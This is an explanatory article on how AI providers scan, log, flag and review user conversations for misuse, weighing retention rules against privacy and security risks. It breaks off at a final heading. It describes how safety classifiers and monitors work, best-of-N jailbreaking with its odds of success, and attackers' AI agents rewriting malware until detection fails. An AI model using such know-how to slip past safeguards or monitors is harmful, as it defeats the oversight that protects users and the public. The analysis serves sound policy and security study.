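# Misuse monitoring in AI services as a target for governments and intruders

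## How AI services watch for misuse and what records this leaves

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run large AI models in data centres and let people use them over the internet. Users share medical worries, source code and business plans with these services, and some ask for help with fraud, hacking or weapons. Misuse monitoring is the scanning, logging and review that a provider does to find harmful use of its models. Safety classifiers, which are programs and often AI models themselves, do most of the scanning by scoring prompts (what users send) or responses for signs of harm. A flag is the record made when a classifier or staff member marks a request, conversation or account as suspect.

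These records help a provider find criminals and spies among its users, but an intruder can steal them and a government can demand them. They enlarge the provider's attack surface, meaning all the points at which someone could get into a system or take data from it. Some people want providers to keep conversations long enough to investigate them. Others consider the stored conversations a greater danger than the misuse, and a third group is trying to build monitoring that works without the provider holding the text.

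Customers reach a model by several routes, and the rules differ between them. Consumers use an app such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Employers buy business versions of those apps, which an administrator manages. Software developers use the API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send requests to the model and receive answers.

### One request, step by step

For example, a chemist at a small biotechnology company might ask about a compound's toxicity using a research assistant that her employer built on OpenAI's API.

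The request arrives with a key that identifies the employer's account. OpenAI may already have checked the employer against business registers and asked whoever set up the account for a government ID and a selfie. The chemist has no OpenAI account of her own, so OpenAI recommends that the employer attach a safety identifier to each request. This is a pseudonym that stays the same for each end user, which the employer makes by hashing (irreversibly scrambling) an email address or staff number. The employer can find out whose identifier it is by hashing its own staff list and comparing the results.

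Consumer accounts tie text to a person more directly. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025), since replaced by a newer version, listed names, email addresses, phone numbers, payment details, device information and IP addresses among the data the company collected. For some uses, Anthropic now also asks for a passport or similar document and a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the contractor Persona holds these images for a period that Anthropic sets. Anthropic can view the records on Persona's platform, for example to decide an appeal, and authorities can obtain them through valid legal process.

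An input classifier scores the chemist's question. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of its model Claude, fine-tuned or prompted for the job, and several can run at once, each looking for one type of harm. Anthropic trained one family of them on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules, which allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The first generation of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training, from 86% to 4.4%. OpenAI sorts requests by level of risk and scans all uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material. The record left by this step is a score, and OpenAI stores such scores next to the text they refer to.

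The model then needs the question in readable form to answer it. It breaks the text into small units, converts them into numbers and calculates a reply from all of them together, so a prompt that was still encrypted when it reached the model would ordinarily produce nonsense. A messaging service can deliver messages it is unable to read, but an AI service ordinarily cannot reply to them. OpenAI encrypts data on its way between the customer and its servers, and again on disk. But the first kind of encryption ends on arrival, and the text is then readable for a time in the memory of machines that the provider controls.

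A service can read text in this sense without a human seeing it or a copy surviving. The models themselves store no prompts or responses, as Microsoft notes in its terms for the OpenAI models it sells through its Azure cloud. Copies come from the features around the models. One of OpenAI's main API services keeps responses for at least 30 days by default so that a developer can continue a conversation, and this copy is separate from anything OpenAI keeps for monitoring. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes a similar arrangement, in which developers get their own logs of calls to Gemini models, with logging on by default for many projects, and Google keeps its abuse-monitoring records elsewhere. One question from the chemist can therefore leave two copies with the same provider, under different rules.

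AI services also check answers before sending them to users. Microsoft evaluates prompts and responses in real time and filters content that exceeds set thresholds. If OpenAI suspects a user of misuse, it may hold back the reply while it runs further checks, and the user receives none of it if it fails them.

The exchange now goes into the abuse-monitoring log, the store of prompts, responses and classifier results that a provider keeps to find and investigate misuse. OpenAI creates these logs by default for nearly all uses of its API (audio transcription is one exception) and keeps them for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer, with no stated upper limit, where the law requires it or where it considers this reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

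Providers that store exchanges can look for patterns across sessions. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a method that Anthropic developed when it first let Claude operate a computer: a model summarises individual interactions, then summarises the summaries, so that a human can see what an account has been doing over time. The method can also clear users who were wrongly flagged. When Anthropic deployed a classifier for nuclear weapons questions, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news, and the summarising system identified them as harmless after processing several together. Providers can do less of this analysis for customers whose text they do not store. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its existing safety systems for such customers assess each interaction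 separately.

Human review comes late in the process and covers a small part of the traffic. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, by default none of the company's staff can read the conversations it retains from its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. As of October 2025, Microsoft's reviewers could retrieve text only by the identifier of a specific request, from locked-down workstations, with a manager's approval each time. For customers in the European Economic Area, the reviewers had to be located there. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a broader review for ChatGPT, in which reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and "any relevant patterns of behavior over time",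 because an automated signal may miss intent or nuance. This is fairer to someone like the chemist, whose question looks worse out of context, but it also means that one flag can lead reviewers to read much more than one message.

Suppose the chemist's questions keep scoring high. OpenAI first returns errors and emails her employer a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model. If her requests carry a safety identifier, OpenAI can block only her instead. It does this when it is highly confident of a violation, at present mainly for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. It cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. ChatGPT users who lose their accounts can appeal. Google starts by emailing developers who use the Gemini API or placing temporary limits on them, and closes accounts only as a last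 resort.

Providers refer a few cases to outside organisations. After a more detailed investigation, OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not named a target, method or time. It also reports accounts involving apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. After a referral, a second organisation has a record of the user that the provider's deletion schedule does not cover.

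### How long the text stays

In consumer apps, users largely decide how long their chats are kept. Under both OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, saved chats stay until the user deletes them. Google automatically deletes Gemini activity after a set period, which the user can change. Even if the user turns off activity saving, Google still monitors chats to protect its users and the public, with some help from human reviewers.

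In business versions of the apps, the employer chooses how long data is kept. OpenAI describes the settings for ChatGPT Enterprise, and Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans* describes those for Claude. For developers on the API, the provider fixes the retention period. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the period for its API, and Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives the one for the Gemini API. Separate terms apply to companies that use AI models through Google's cloud business.

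| Provider | Service | How long it keeps ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, consumer plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats, up to 30 days |
| OpenAI | API | Up to 30 days in the abuse-monitoring log |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | Until the user deletes them, unless the employer sets a limit of 90 days or more |
| Anthropic | Claude, consumer plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
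| Anthropic | API | Up to 30 days; at least 30 days for covered models |
| Anthropic | Claude Enterprise | Indefinitely, unless the employer sets a limit of 30 days or more |
| Google | Gemini app | 18 months by default |
| Google | Gemini API | 55 days (as of February 2026) |
| Google | Google Cloud | Only prompts that a classifier finds suspicious, up to 90 days; for "Advanced AI" models, all prompts and responses, up to 30 days |

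Anthropic describes its default retention of API data in two ways. On its page for business customers, it says it deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that the company does not retain conversation content by default, except for covered models. The two descriptions may differ only in wording, since 30 days is an upper limit. But Anthropic also offers a separate no-retention agreement, which would have little point if it already kept nothing, so a careful customer would assume the 30 days.

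Covered models are those Anthropic considers capable enough to require retention of prompts and responses by default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, designated on June 9, 2026, to Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, added on November 9. The rule applies on every platform that offers them, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. It changed little for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already kept, but organisations with no-retention agreements must now turn on retention for any workspace where they want to use these models. On Google's cloud the text stays in Google's systems, but Google requires customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to turn on data sharing with Anthropic, so both companies handle the data.

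A flag changes these periods far more than the choice of plan does. Anthropic keeps flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. Its business and consumer terms both gave these figures in mid-2026, and its more recent API documentation repeats the two years. Flagged text can therefore be kept about 24 times as long as an ordinary API exchange. Anthropic can keep the score for five years after deleting the text, and would then have a record that a classifier found a conversation suspect without the conversation that could show whether the classifier was right.

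Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing them. ZDR is available only to organisations that apply and are approved, not to consumers. OpenAI also offers a weaker version, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps the customer's text out of the abuse-monitoring log but still allows features that store data for the customer's own use.

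Zero data retention (ZDR) agreements still allow some data to be kept. OpenAI retains images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review and report them. Anthropic may keep any flagged session for up to two years, even under a ZDR agreement. It has given some eligible customers a temporary option to use the Fable models under ZDR, until it can offer monitoring with customer-held storage. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular models for particular customers, with written notice. It can then either keep their text in encrypted logs that are closed to human reviewers unless the law requires otherwise, or keep and read only what its classifiers flag.

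Google uses the term ZDR more loosely. It may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days for the models it classes as Google Frontier Models, at present a version of Gemini 4 with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. For customers with a negotiated master agreement, Google describes these logs as adhering to ZDR standards, because they sit inside the customer's own cloud environment and Google's staff have no right to review them. That may satisfy a company concerned mainly about Google's employees, but it gives less protection against theft or a court order, because the text still exists. Even if a customer encrypts all its other data with customer-managed keys, which it controls and without which nobody can read the data, Google does not encrypt these logs with them. Anthropic lets eligible organisations add such keys for covered models.

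### What an outsider could take

An intruder, a dishonest employee or a government could want several things from this chain, and a short retention period protects only some of them.

- The conversations are the most obvious prize. An API log usually holds a few weeks of them, while the history in a consumer or business app can go back years. Monitoring also sorts them, and gathers the ones that look most incriminating into a smaller store with a longer life.
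- A link to a real identity turns text into evidence about someone. Account details, payment records, IP addresses and identity documents all supply it. Separating text from names gives limited protection while the provider can reverse it: under its 2025 policy Anthropic detached flagged text from the user's ID before training its safety models on it, but could reattach the two to enforce its rules.
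- The list of flagged accounts is valuable without any text. A foreign intelligence service could learn from it which of its own operators the provider had noticed. Copies can exist outside the provider too, since Microsoft offers business customers a report that lists potentially abusive users and stores the results in a database that the customer connects.
- Detection rules include the written instructions behind the classifiers, the blocklists and the thresholds. Someone who had them could rehearse a request until it passed. Deleting users' conversations does nothing to protect these.
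- The reviewers' tools give access to the text of many customers from one place. Microsoft's managerial approvals and Anthropic's unalterable access log both treat a reviewer's account as something that a thief might use, or that the reviewer might misuse.
- The channel for legal requests consists of the staff and systems that receive official demands, find the data and hand it over. A person who could pass as a police officer might get records through it without breaking into anything, and a real officer might ask for more than the law allows.

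People compare AI monitoring with lawful interception, a function built into a telephone or data network so that authorities can listen under legal authority. In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires carriers to build it in. When an agency presents a valid order, the carrier activates the function for the relevant line and the network sends the agency a copy of the traffic. In both cases, a company maintains a central means of reading private communications, restricts it to authorised people and approved purposes, and has to keep everyone else from using it. However, a carrier turns on a wiretap for a named target after an outside authority asks for it, whereas an AI provider scans nearly all of its customers' traffic from the start, under its own rules, and often has the text in storage before any authority asks.

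## The case for keeping and reviewing conversations

Supporters of retention argue that a provider often cannot tell that an account deserves investigation until it looks at weeks of requests together, which it can only do if it has kept them. Anthropic acted on this view on June 9, 2026, when it introduced the 30-day retention rule for covered models with the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. These are the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 is for general use and has more safeguards, while Mythos 5 is for approved partners. The research firm Forrester pointed out in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that the rule overrode zero-retention terms customers had already negotiated, with no opt-out.

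The argument for keeping and reviewing conversations is that blocking alone probably can't stop all misuse. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about, say, hacking, a less capable model answers instead. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many harmful requests, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief trial, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent them all. It aims to make any that remain so slow and costly to use that it can catch the people using them before they can do it at scale. To do that, it needs some record of what each account has done.

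Anthropic is mainly worried about people who reword a blocked request until it works, campaigns spread over many sessions and accounts, and attackers using a customer's stolen credentials. It argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that scanning each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough for any of these.

### Rewording a blocked request

In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. If each variation independently has a 0.5% chance of producing the harmful answer, the chance that 500 variations all fail is 0.995 to the power of 500, or about 8%. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once about 92% of the time, even though the safeguard stops 99.5% of attempts.

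Suppose also that the classifier flags 1% of these variations and 0.05% of ordinary requests. After 500 requests, the attacker's account would have about 5 flags on average, compared with 0.25 for an ordinary account. This difference is only visible across many requests, because any one flag could easily be a mistake. If the provider investigated every account with three or more flags, it would catch about 88% of such attackers and flag only about 0.2% of ordinary accounts with the same amount of traffic for investigation.

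However, the provider could do all of this without storing any conversations. It could delete each prompt as soon as the classifier had scored it and keep only a counter for each account. Rewording is the easiest of Anthropic's reasons to understand, but on its own it justifies keeping only that counter.

The argument for keeping text is that a count of flags omits information the provider needs. On these invented figures, the attacker gets a harmful answer before drawing a third flag about 70% of the time. After the third flag, the provider knows that the account is suspicious but cannot find out what the attacker learned, especially if the successful request was one of the 99% that drew no flag. An attacker could also send ten requests from each of 50 accounts. Each account would average only 0.1 flags, and the provider would need something else to connect them, such as the near-identical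 wording of the prompts.

Keeping the text of requests also helps innocent users who are flagged by mistake. If a million ordinary accounts each sent 500 requests, about 2,000 accounts would reach three flags by chance, and a reviewer who could read the requests could clear them. Anthropic says one purpose of the rule is to reduce false positives. But this is a weaker reason for storing everything, because Anthropic's ZDR terms already let it keep flagged sessions.

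### Misuse that leaves no flags to count

Some misuse is made up of requests that are each acceptable on their own. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) includes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security professional might ask either question, so a classifier that checks each conversation separately may flag neither. OpenAI was announcing an alternative to Anthropic's rule requiring data logs, so the two companies agreed about the problem but disagreed about who should hold the data.

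Stolen credentials are a better argument for retention, because the customer whose text the provider keeps may also be the victim. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report on the dangers of its models, Anthropic had seen attackers use a customer's compromised account or API key against that customer's own systems, employees or clients. It caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. A provider can notice some thefts from non-content data, such as a new IP address or a jump in volume. But a careful thief can imitate the owner's traffic, and then the most obvious difference may be in the content of the requests.

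Stored text is also useful when classifiers fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers an example from the same risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models used them without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. About 50,000 people had this access, and the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the recording of flags, as ai.rud.is notes. A count of flags would have shown nothing for those eleven months. Anthropic still had transcripts, so it could run a new classifier over them. This flagged 62 transcripts, excluding authorised attempts to break the safeguards, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

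This is the clearest example of something only stored text could have done. But it fits the June rule poorly, because a 30-day log would have covered only about the last month of the gap. A month of text is more useful when the provider discovers a problem quickly. For example, a provider that learns of a new jailbreak can search recent traffic for other people who used it.

### Campaigns found through the records

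Providers have published several investigations of state and criminal users. In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign whose operators used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, it had seen the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, according to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

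Russian speakers ran one of these operations, and Anthropic considers its methods consistent with Russian state espionage. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operators exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole the development kit for a drone's vision system, and spent several days working out how the system functioned. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Anthropic could see that their AI agents checked whether security products had detected their malware and, if so, rewrote it until the products no longer did. Flags could have alerted Anthropic to a problem with these accounts, but Anthropic would have needed the content of the conversations to identify the targets and understand the methods.

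The same report contains the best public evidence on stolen credentials. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, using only stolen API keys for a month. The attacker's software rotated between keys so that its requests blended in with the owners' own. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the attacker had broken into at least 14. The attacker took about 140,000 records from one campaign-management platform, including people's political opinions. In a separate case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If such a key belonged to a customer with ZDR, Anthropic would have only the flagged sessions to investigate.

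Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and that ChatGPT refused. The same user had also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert influence operations against opponents in China and abroad. From this evidence, OpenAI inferred a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent. The refusal only withheld help with one campaign. OpenAI could learn much more about the organisation behind it from the status reports, even though editing them looked like ordinary office work.

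AI companies can also see operations earlier than others can. A social network usually notices an influence campaign once its posts are circulating, while Anthropic may see people choosing targets and writing the material. Anthropic found that most of the content in its influence cases drew little or no real engagement, and in several cases it intervened before the operation built an audience.

These investigations are good evidence for keeping records, but they are less relevant to the June rule. Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos models, and it was a case of illicit distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Anthropic found the rest on models the rule did not cover, so it is unclear how much more it would find by extending retention to customers with ZDR, most of whom presumably have no bad intentions. The strongest evidence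 on that point is still the risk report's brief statement about stolen keys.

Outsiders can check parts of these accounts. Anthropic published IP addresses, domains and malware names, which other companies can look for in their own systems. Microsoft had independently described in July 2026 how the Russian-speaking group attacked hotel guests through the Wi-Fi. But Anthropic left most of the victims unnamed, and outsiders have no access to the full conversations. They can confirm that an attack came from a particular address more easily than what Claude did in it. They also cannot tell how many innocent customers' conversations the reviewers read.

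### Promises about the stored text

Anthropic accepts that the stored conversations are sensitive, and its case depends partly on how well it protects them. It described its safeguards in a white paper, *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Retention and Review*, which the lawyer Richard Lutkus cites in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (2026). Forrester notes that the paper also covers when Anthropic keeps data beyond 30 days. Anthropic promised not to use the data to train new models or for any purpose unrelated to safety, in addition to the approved reviewers and unalterable access log described earlier.

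The public promises became looser within weeks. On launch day, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* stated that reviewers would use tools that prevented them from exporting, copying or downloading conversations. By July, Anthropic had dropped that sentence. Other changes were smaller:

- At launch, staff could open a conversation only if it had been flagged for "potential serious harm" or the customer had asked in writing. The later text requires a controlled process and gives a flag for potential harm as one example of when review can happen.
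- At launch, the exceptions to deletion after 30 days were safety investigations and legal requirements. The later text replaces safety investigations with anything that the automated systems have flagged.

Anthropic may have corrected the description without changing what its staff do, but a customer who relied on the June wording now has a weaker commitment.

Eligible customers can check some of this themselves. Under Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, they receive a notice when an Anthropic reviewer manually views their prompts or responses. A newer feature, still in beta, also records these notices in a signed, append-only log that customers can verify independently of the systems that run the models. The log makes it hard to remove an entry later, but customers cannot tell from it whether every viewing was recorded. It also leaves out automated processing, including the safety classifiers,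 so it doesn't show how often software scanned a conversation or with what result.

### What the rule cost

In a passage of the August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that customers used to ZDR would dislike the rule. It also saw real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but considered the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. OpenAI did not follow. Anthropic's willingness to lose customers is good evidence that it believed its argument, but it doesn't show that the argument was right.

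*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The difficulty was greatest for people with a professional duty of confidentiality. Lutkus warned lawyers, doctors and financial firms that Anthropic would now keep their clients' documents for at least 30 days, and that staff might read them if something was flagged. He did not consider limits on reviewers equivalent to storing no copy.

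The ARC Prize Foundation tests the abstract reasoning of AI models. Its tests are useful only if developers have not seen the questions, so it requires a ZDR agreement from every provider whose models it tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 and offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over its questions. Anthropic had said it would not train on the retained data, but ARC Prize's requirement applies whether or not it trusts such a promise. As a result, the public lost an independent measurement of a model that Anthropic considered capable enough to need the retention rule.

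The security chiefs of two customers, Databricks and Stripe, endorsed Anthropic's approach on launch day. Although Stripe had backed the original rule, it later also praised Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's planned system for keeping the monitored data in the customer's own cloud.

Lutkus records that a US government export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw both models on June 12, and that it restored them on July 1. In September, Anthropic introduced the temporary ZDR option for eligible customers, and The Stack reported that the new policy was for customers put off by the original one. Customers with ZDR had therefore faced the strict rule without this exception for only about nine weeks.

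The temporary offer is hard to reconcile with the claim that retention was essential. Anthropic may reasonably think a large bank is unlikely to plan a cyberattack. But the bank's API key can still be stolen, and Anthropic had given stolen keys as one of its main reasons for storing such customers' conversations.

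## The case that the records are the greater danger

Anthropic's case for retention depends on keeping the stored text secure, and critics doubt that any company can guarantee this. Computer security researchers have warned for decades that surveillance systems attract intruders and often fail to keep them out. Civil-liberties groups add that the records can do harm even if nobody steals them, because governments can demand them and people who know this may stop asking sensitive questions.

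### Access built for one party

The security argument is older than chatbots. The director of the FBI and the British prime minister wanted exceptional access, a built-in way for the authorities to read encrypted data. In *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), fifteen computer scientists and security experts responded that nobody knew how to give police this access without also making it easier for criminals and foreign spies to get in. They did not object to lawful surveillance as such.

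Their clearest example concerns old messages. Many services encrypt each exchange with a new key and then delete the key, a practice called forward secrecy. An intruder can read only the messages sent between the break-in and its discovery. For police to read last year's messages, somebody has to keep a key that opens them, and anyone who steals that key can read the whole year's messages.

Such a key would attract the strongest attackers, since one theft would open everything. Its owner would normally keep it offline or split it between several people, but police want access quickly, which makes both precautions impractical. The extra machinery would also have flaws, because each new feature can interact with existing ones in ways its designers did not expect, and a feature meant to work in secret is hard to test. Abelson and colleagues note that when the NSA, the US signals intelligence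 agency, tested telephone switches built for wiretapping, it found security problems in all of them.

Five of the group had made a similar argument seven years earlier in *Risking Communications Security* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2008), which studied a 2007 US law that allowed wiretapping without a warrant if one party seemed to be abroad. Unknown intruders had recently used a Greek phone network's wiretapping functions to listen to the prime minister. But Bellovin and colleagues considered trusted insiders the greatest threat. Their example was Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow and used his authorised access to the bureau's computers to follow the investigation aimed at him. A spy employed by an AI company could use its list of flagged accounts in much the same way.

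They also warned that "surveillance architectures rarely go away", and that people find new uses for them. Phone companies kept call records for purposes such as billing and network planning. Investigators could then use these records to work out whom a suspect knew, including from calls made before anyone suspected the person. Using a system for purposes beyond its original one is called function creep. It creates security problems because the designers of the protections did not have the new uses in mind.

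### What people tell a chatbot

Blaze wrote in *Warrantless wiretaps, redux* that these risks should worry police and national security officials at least as much as civil-liberties advocates. The advocates also worry about what the records contain. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, compares a chat to a handwritten diary. Its examples are questions about how to get abortion pills, stay safe at a protest or escape an abusive relationship. None of these is a misuse of AI, but a record of any of them could hurt the person who asked.

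People confide in chatbots. PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026) describes an online survey of 1,944 American adults, in which 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they kept from people close to them. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% of whom considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents rated these conversations as more sensitive than email or social media posts.

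Some critics object to monitoring even when it catches spies. In February 2024, Microsoft announced that it and OpenAI had found state-backed hackers using AI models. Schneier (2024) concluded in *Microsoft Is Spying on Users of Its AI Tools* that the companies could only have known this by spying on chat sessions. Several readers disagreed. One compared the monitoring to an email provider's spam filter, and another suggested that the companies might have identified the hackers by other means and looked at their sessions afterwards. The spam filter comparison works well for a program that scores a message and keeps only the score, but less well for a provider that stores flagged conversations for two years and lets staff read them.

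### Evidence that people hold back

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about the US government's internet surveillance. This let researchers compare what people looked up before and after learning that they might be watched. Jon Penney did this in 2016 with 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as dirty bombs and nuclear enrichment. He counted the articles' monthly page views over 32 months, 81 million in all.

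Average monthly views fell 19%, from about 2.78 million before the revelations to 2.25 million afterwards. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the news from a general decline, so Penney also fitted a trend line to each period and measured the gap between the two lines in June 2013. The immediate drop was more than 30%, or about 24% after he corrected for the article on Hamas, whose readership had soared during two conflicts in Gaza. With that correction, views had been rising by about 41,000 a month beforehand and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards.

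Penney had no true control group, because the news could have affected everyone, but he compared the results with traffic to other articles. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, praised his method but noted that he had counted only desktop views at a time when readers were moving to phones. That shift could explain some of the long decline, but it is a poor explanation for a sudden drop. An earlier study of Google searches, which used a similar approach, found a fall of only 5%. Some people therefore probably avoided these subjects, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

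Festic, Büchi and colleagues, in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, tested the idea with an experiment. Over six weeks in 2023, they sent 19 prompts to each of 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland, randomising each time whether the person saw an account of digital surveillance. People felt less comfortable searching for information, sharing opinions and disclosing personal details when they had seen more of these accounts than usual. But people who saw more of them overall were not reliably less comfortable than people who saw fewer. The experiment measured comfort, and people may still ask a question they feel uneasy about.

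Many AI users seem to do that. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, nearly half had discussed health with ChatGPT and over a third had discussed their finances. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, in both states that ban abortion and states that allow it. Most accepted the privacy risks in return for useful answers. Abortion was the main exception, and some were also reluctant to share information about sexually transmitted infections or their sexual orientation. The study included only people who had already asked chatbots such questions, so it left out anyone who had been too afraid to ask.

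People may also ask freely because they overestimate their protection. The 21 people interviewed for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) used chatbots for mental health support and tended to feel that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Kaleva and colleagues point out that these participants often assumed that safeguards such as the US medical privacy law applied to their chats. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026), only 25% of people knew that the government can subpoena AI chats. DuckDuckGo sells a private AI service and benefits from such concerns, but if its figure is roughly right, more people could hold back as they learn about the records.

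None of these studies compared people's use of an AI service with and without retention. The evidence is good enough to take the effect seriously for subjects such as abortion, where users fear prosecution, but it is little help in judging whether a 30-day log would change what a programmer or an accountant asks.

### What the critics ask for

EFF wants AI companies to hold less data that the authorities could obtain and to require a warrant before handing over conversations. It also asks them to promise three things:

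- They will fight bulk orders in court, such as demands to search every user's data for a particular phrase.
- They will tell users about a legal demand before complying, so that users can challenge it themselves.
- They will regularly publish the number of demands they receive, with a separate count of bulk orders.

EFF also wants state and federal laws that minimise what companies collect, use, retain and disclose. The same reasoning supports keeping data for less time. Stanford CIS (2025), an internet policy centre at Stanford Law School, argued that the more data OpenAI stores, the more investigators will find. It also complained that OpenAI's reports on government requests were only one page long.

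According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, federal courts had apparently not yet decided whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories, or whether they lose it by sharing the text with a company. The law is therefore less settled than EFF suggests when it maintains that the US Constitution already requires a warrant for chat logs.

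Warrants, notices and published counts protect people only from governments. Collecting less also protects them from thieves, and it doesn't depend on a company's willingness to go to court. EFF cites Google, which for years complied with orders to identify everyone whose phone had been near a certain place. Google then changed its technology in a way that made this information difficult, if not impossible, to produce.

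Others would keep the monitoring but limit it by law. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) suggests that a law could restrict scanning to signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons. It could also require the data to be deleted after a set period unless a court issued a warrant, and forbid police from using it to pursue lesser crimes. Independent boards would watch for function creep. These limits would address many of EFF's concerns about governments, but a later legislature could remove them and leave the scanning in place, as Bellovin and colleagues would expect.

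### When the provider already reads the text

*Keys under doormats* was mainly about services that could not read their users' messages and that governments wanted to add that ability. An AI provider already reads prompts to answer them, so it has access to them even without monitoring. However, Abelson and colleagues stated that their analysis also covered direct access to unencrypted data, and gave the example of a Google database of surveillance targets that Chinese agents had broken into, presumably for counterintelligence.

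Stored records let an intruder take text from before the break-in. If a provider deletes text immediately, an intruder can take only what passes through during the break-in. If it keeps a 30-day log, an intruder who stays for five days can take 35 days of text, seven times as much. An intruder who stays for 300 days can take 330 days of text, only 10% more than without the log. Short retention therefore helps most against intruders whom the provider catches quickly. It may help more than these figures suggest, because copying one database is usually easier than capturing text as it passes through the memory of many machines.

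The log is also a concentrated target, like the police's keys. Encryption protects the log less than it would protect an archive that nobody needs to open, because reviewers have to read flagged conversations promptly, which requires keeping the means of decryption readily available.

The complexity argument is weaker here. Exceptional access would have required companies to check requests from thousands of police agencies worldwide. Misuse monitoring is a company's own system, and the company can tell users that it exists. Bellovin and colleagues themselves noted that phone companies can listen to calls for quality control with a much simpler system than a wiretap, which has to follow a particular person without leaving a trace. AI monitoring is harder than quality control because it has to connect one person's requests across sessions and accounts. Its exceptions for different groups of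 users can also fail, as Anthropic's exemption for its contractors did.

It is too early to know whether AI monitoring will outlast the policies that limit it. Anthropic weakened its description of the reviewers' tools within weeks, but by September it was letting some customers avoid retention again. A provider can delete a log more easily than a phone company can remove a function from its switches. The greater risk is probably that someone will find another use for the logged text before the provider deletes it.

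Removing the abuse-monitoring log would do little to protect most consumers, whose chat histories stay in their accounts anyway. For them, monitoring mainly adds copies of flagged chats that can remain after the user deletes the originals. The argument against retention is strongest for business customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because without the log there would be almost no stored text to steal.

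### Logs that catch intruders

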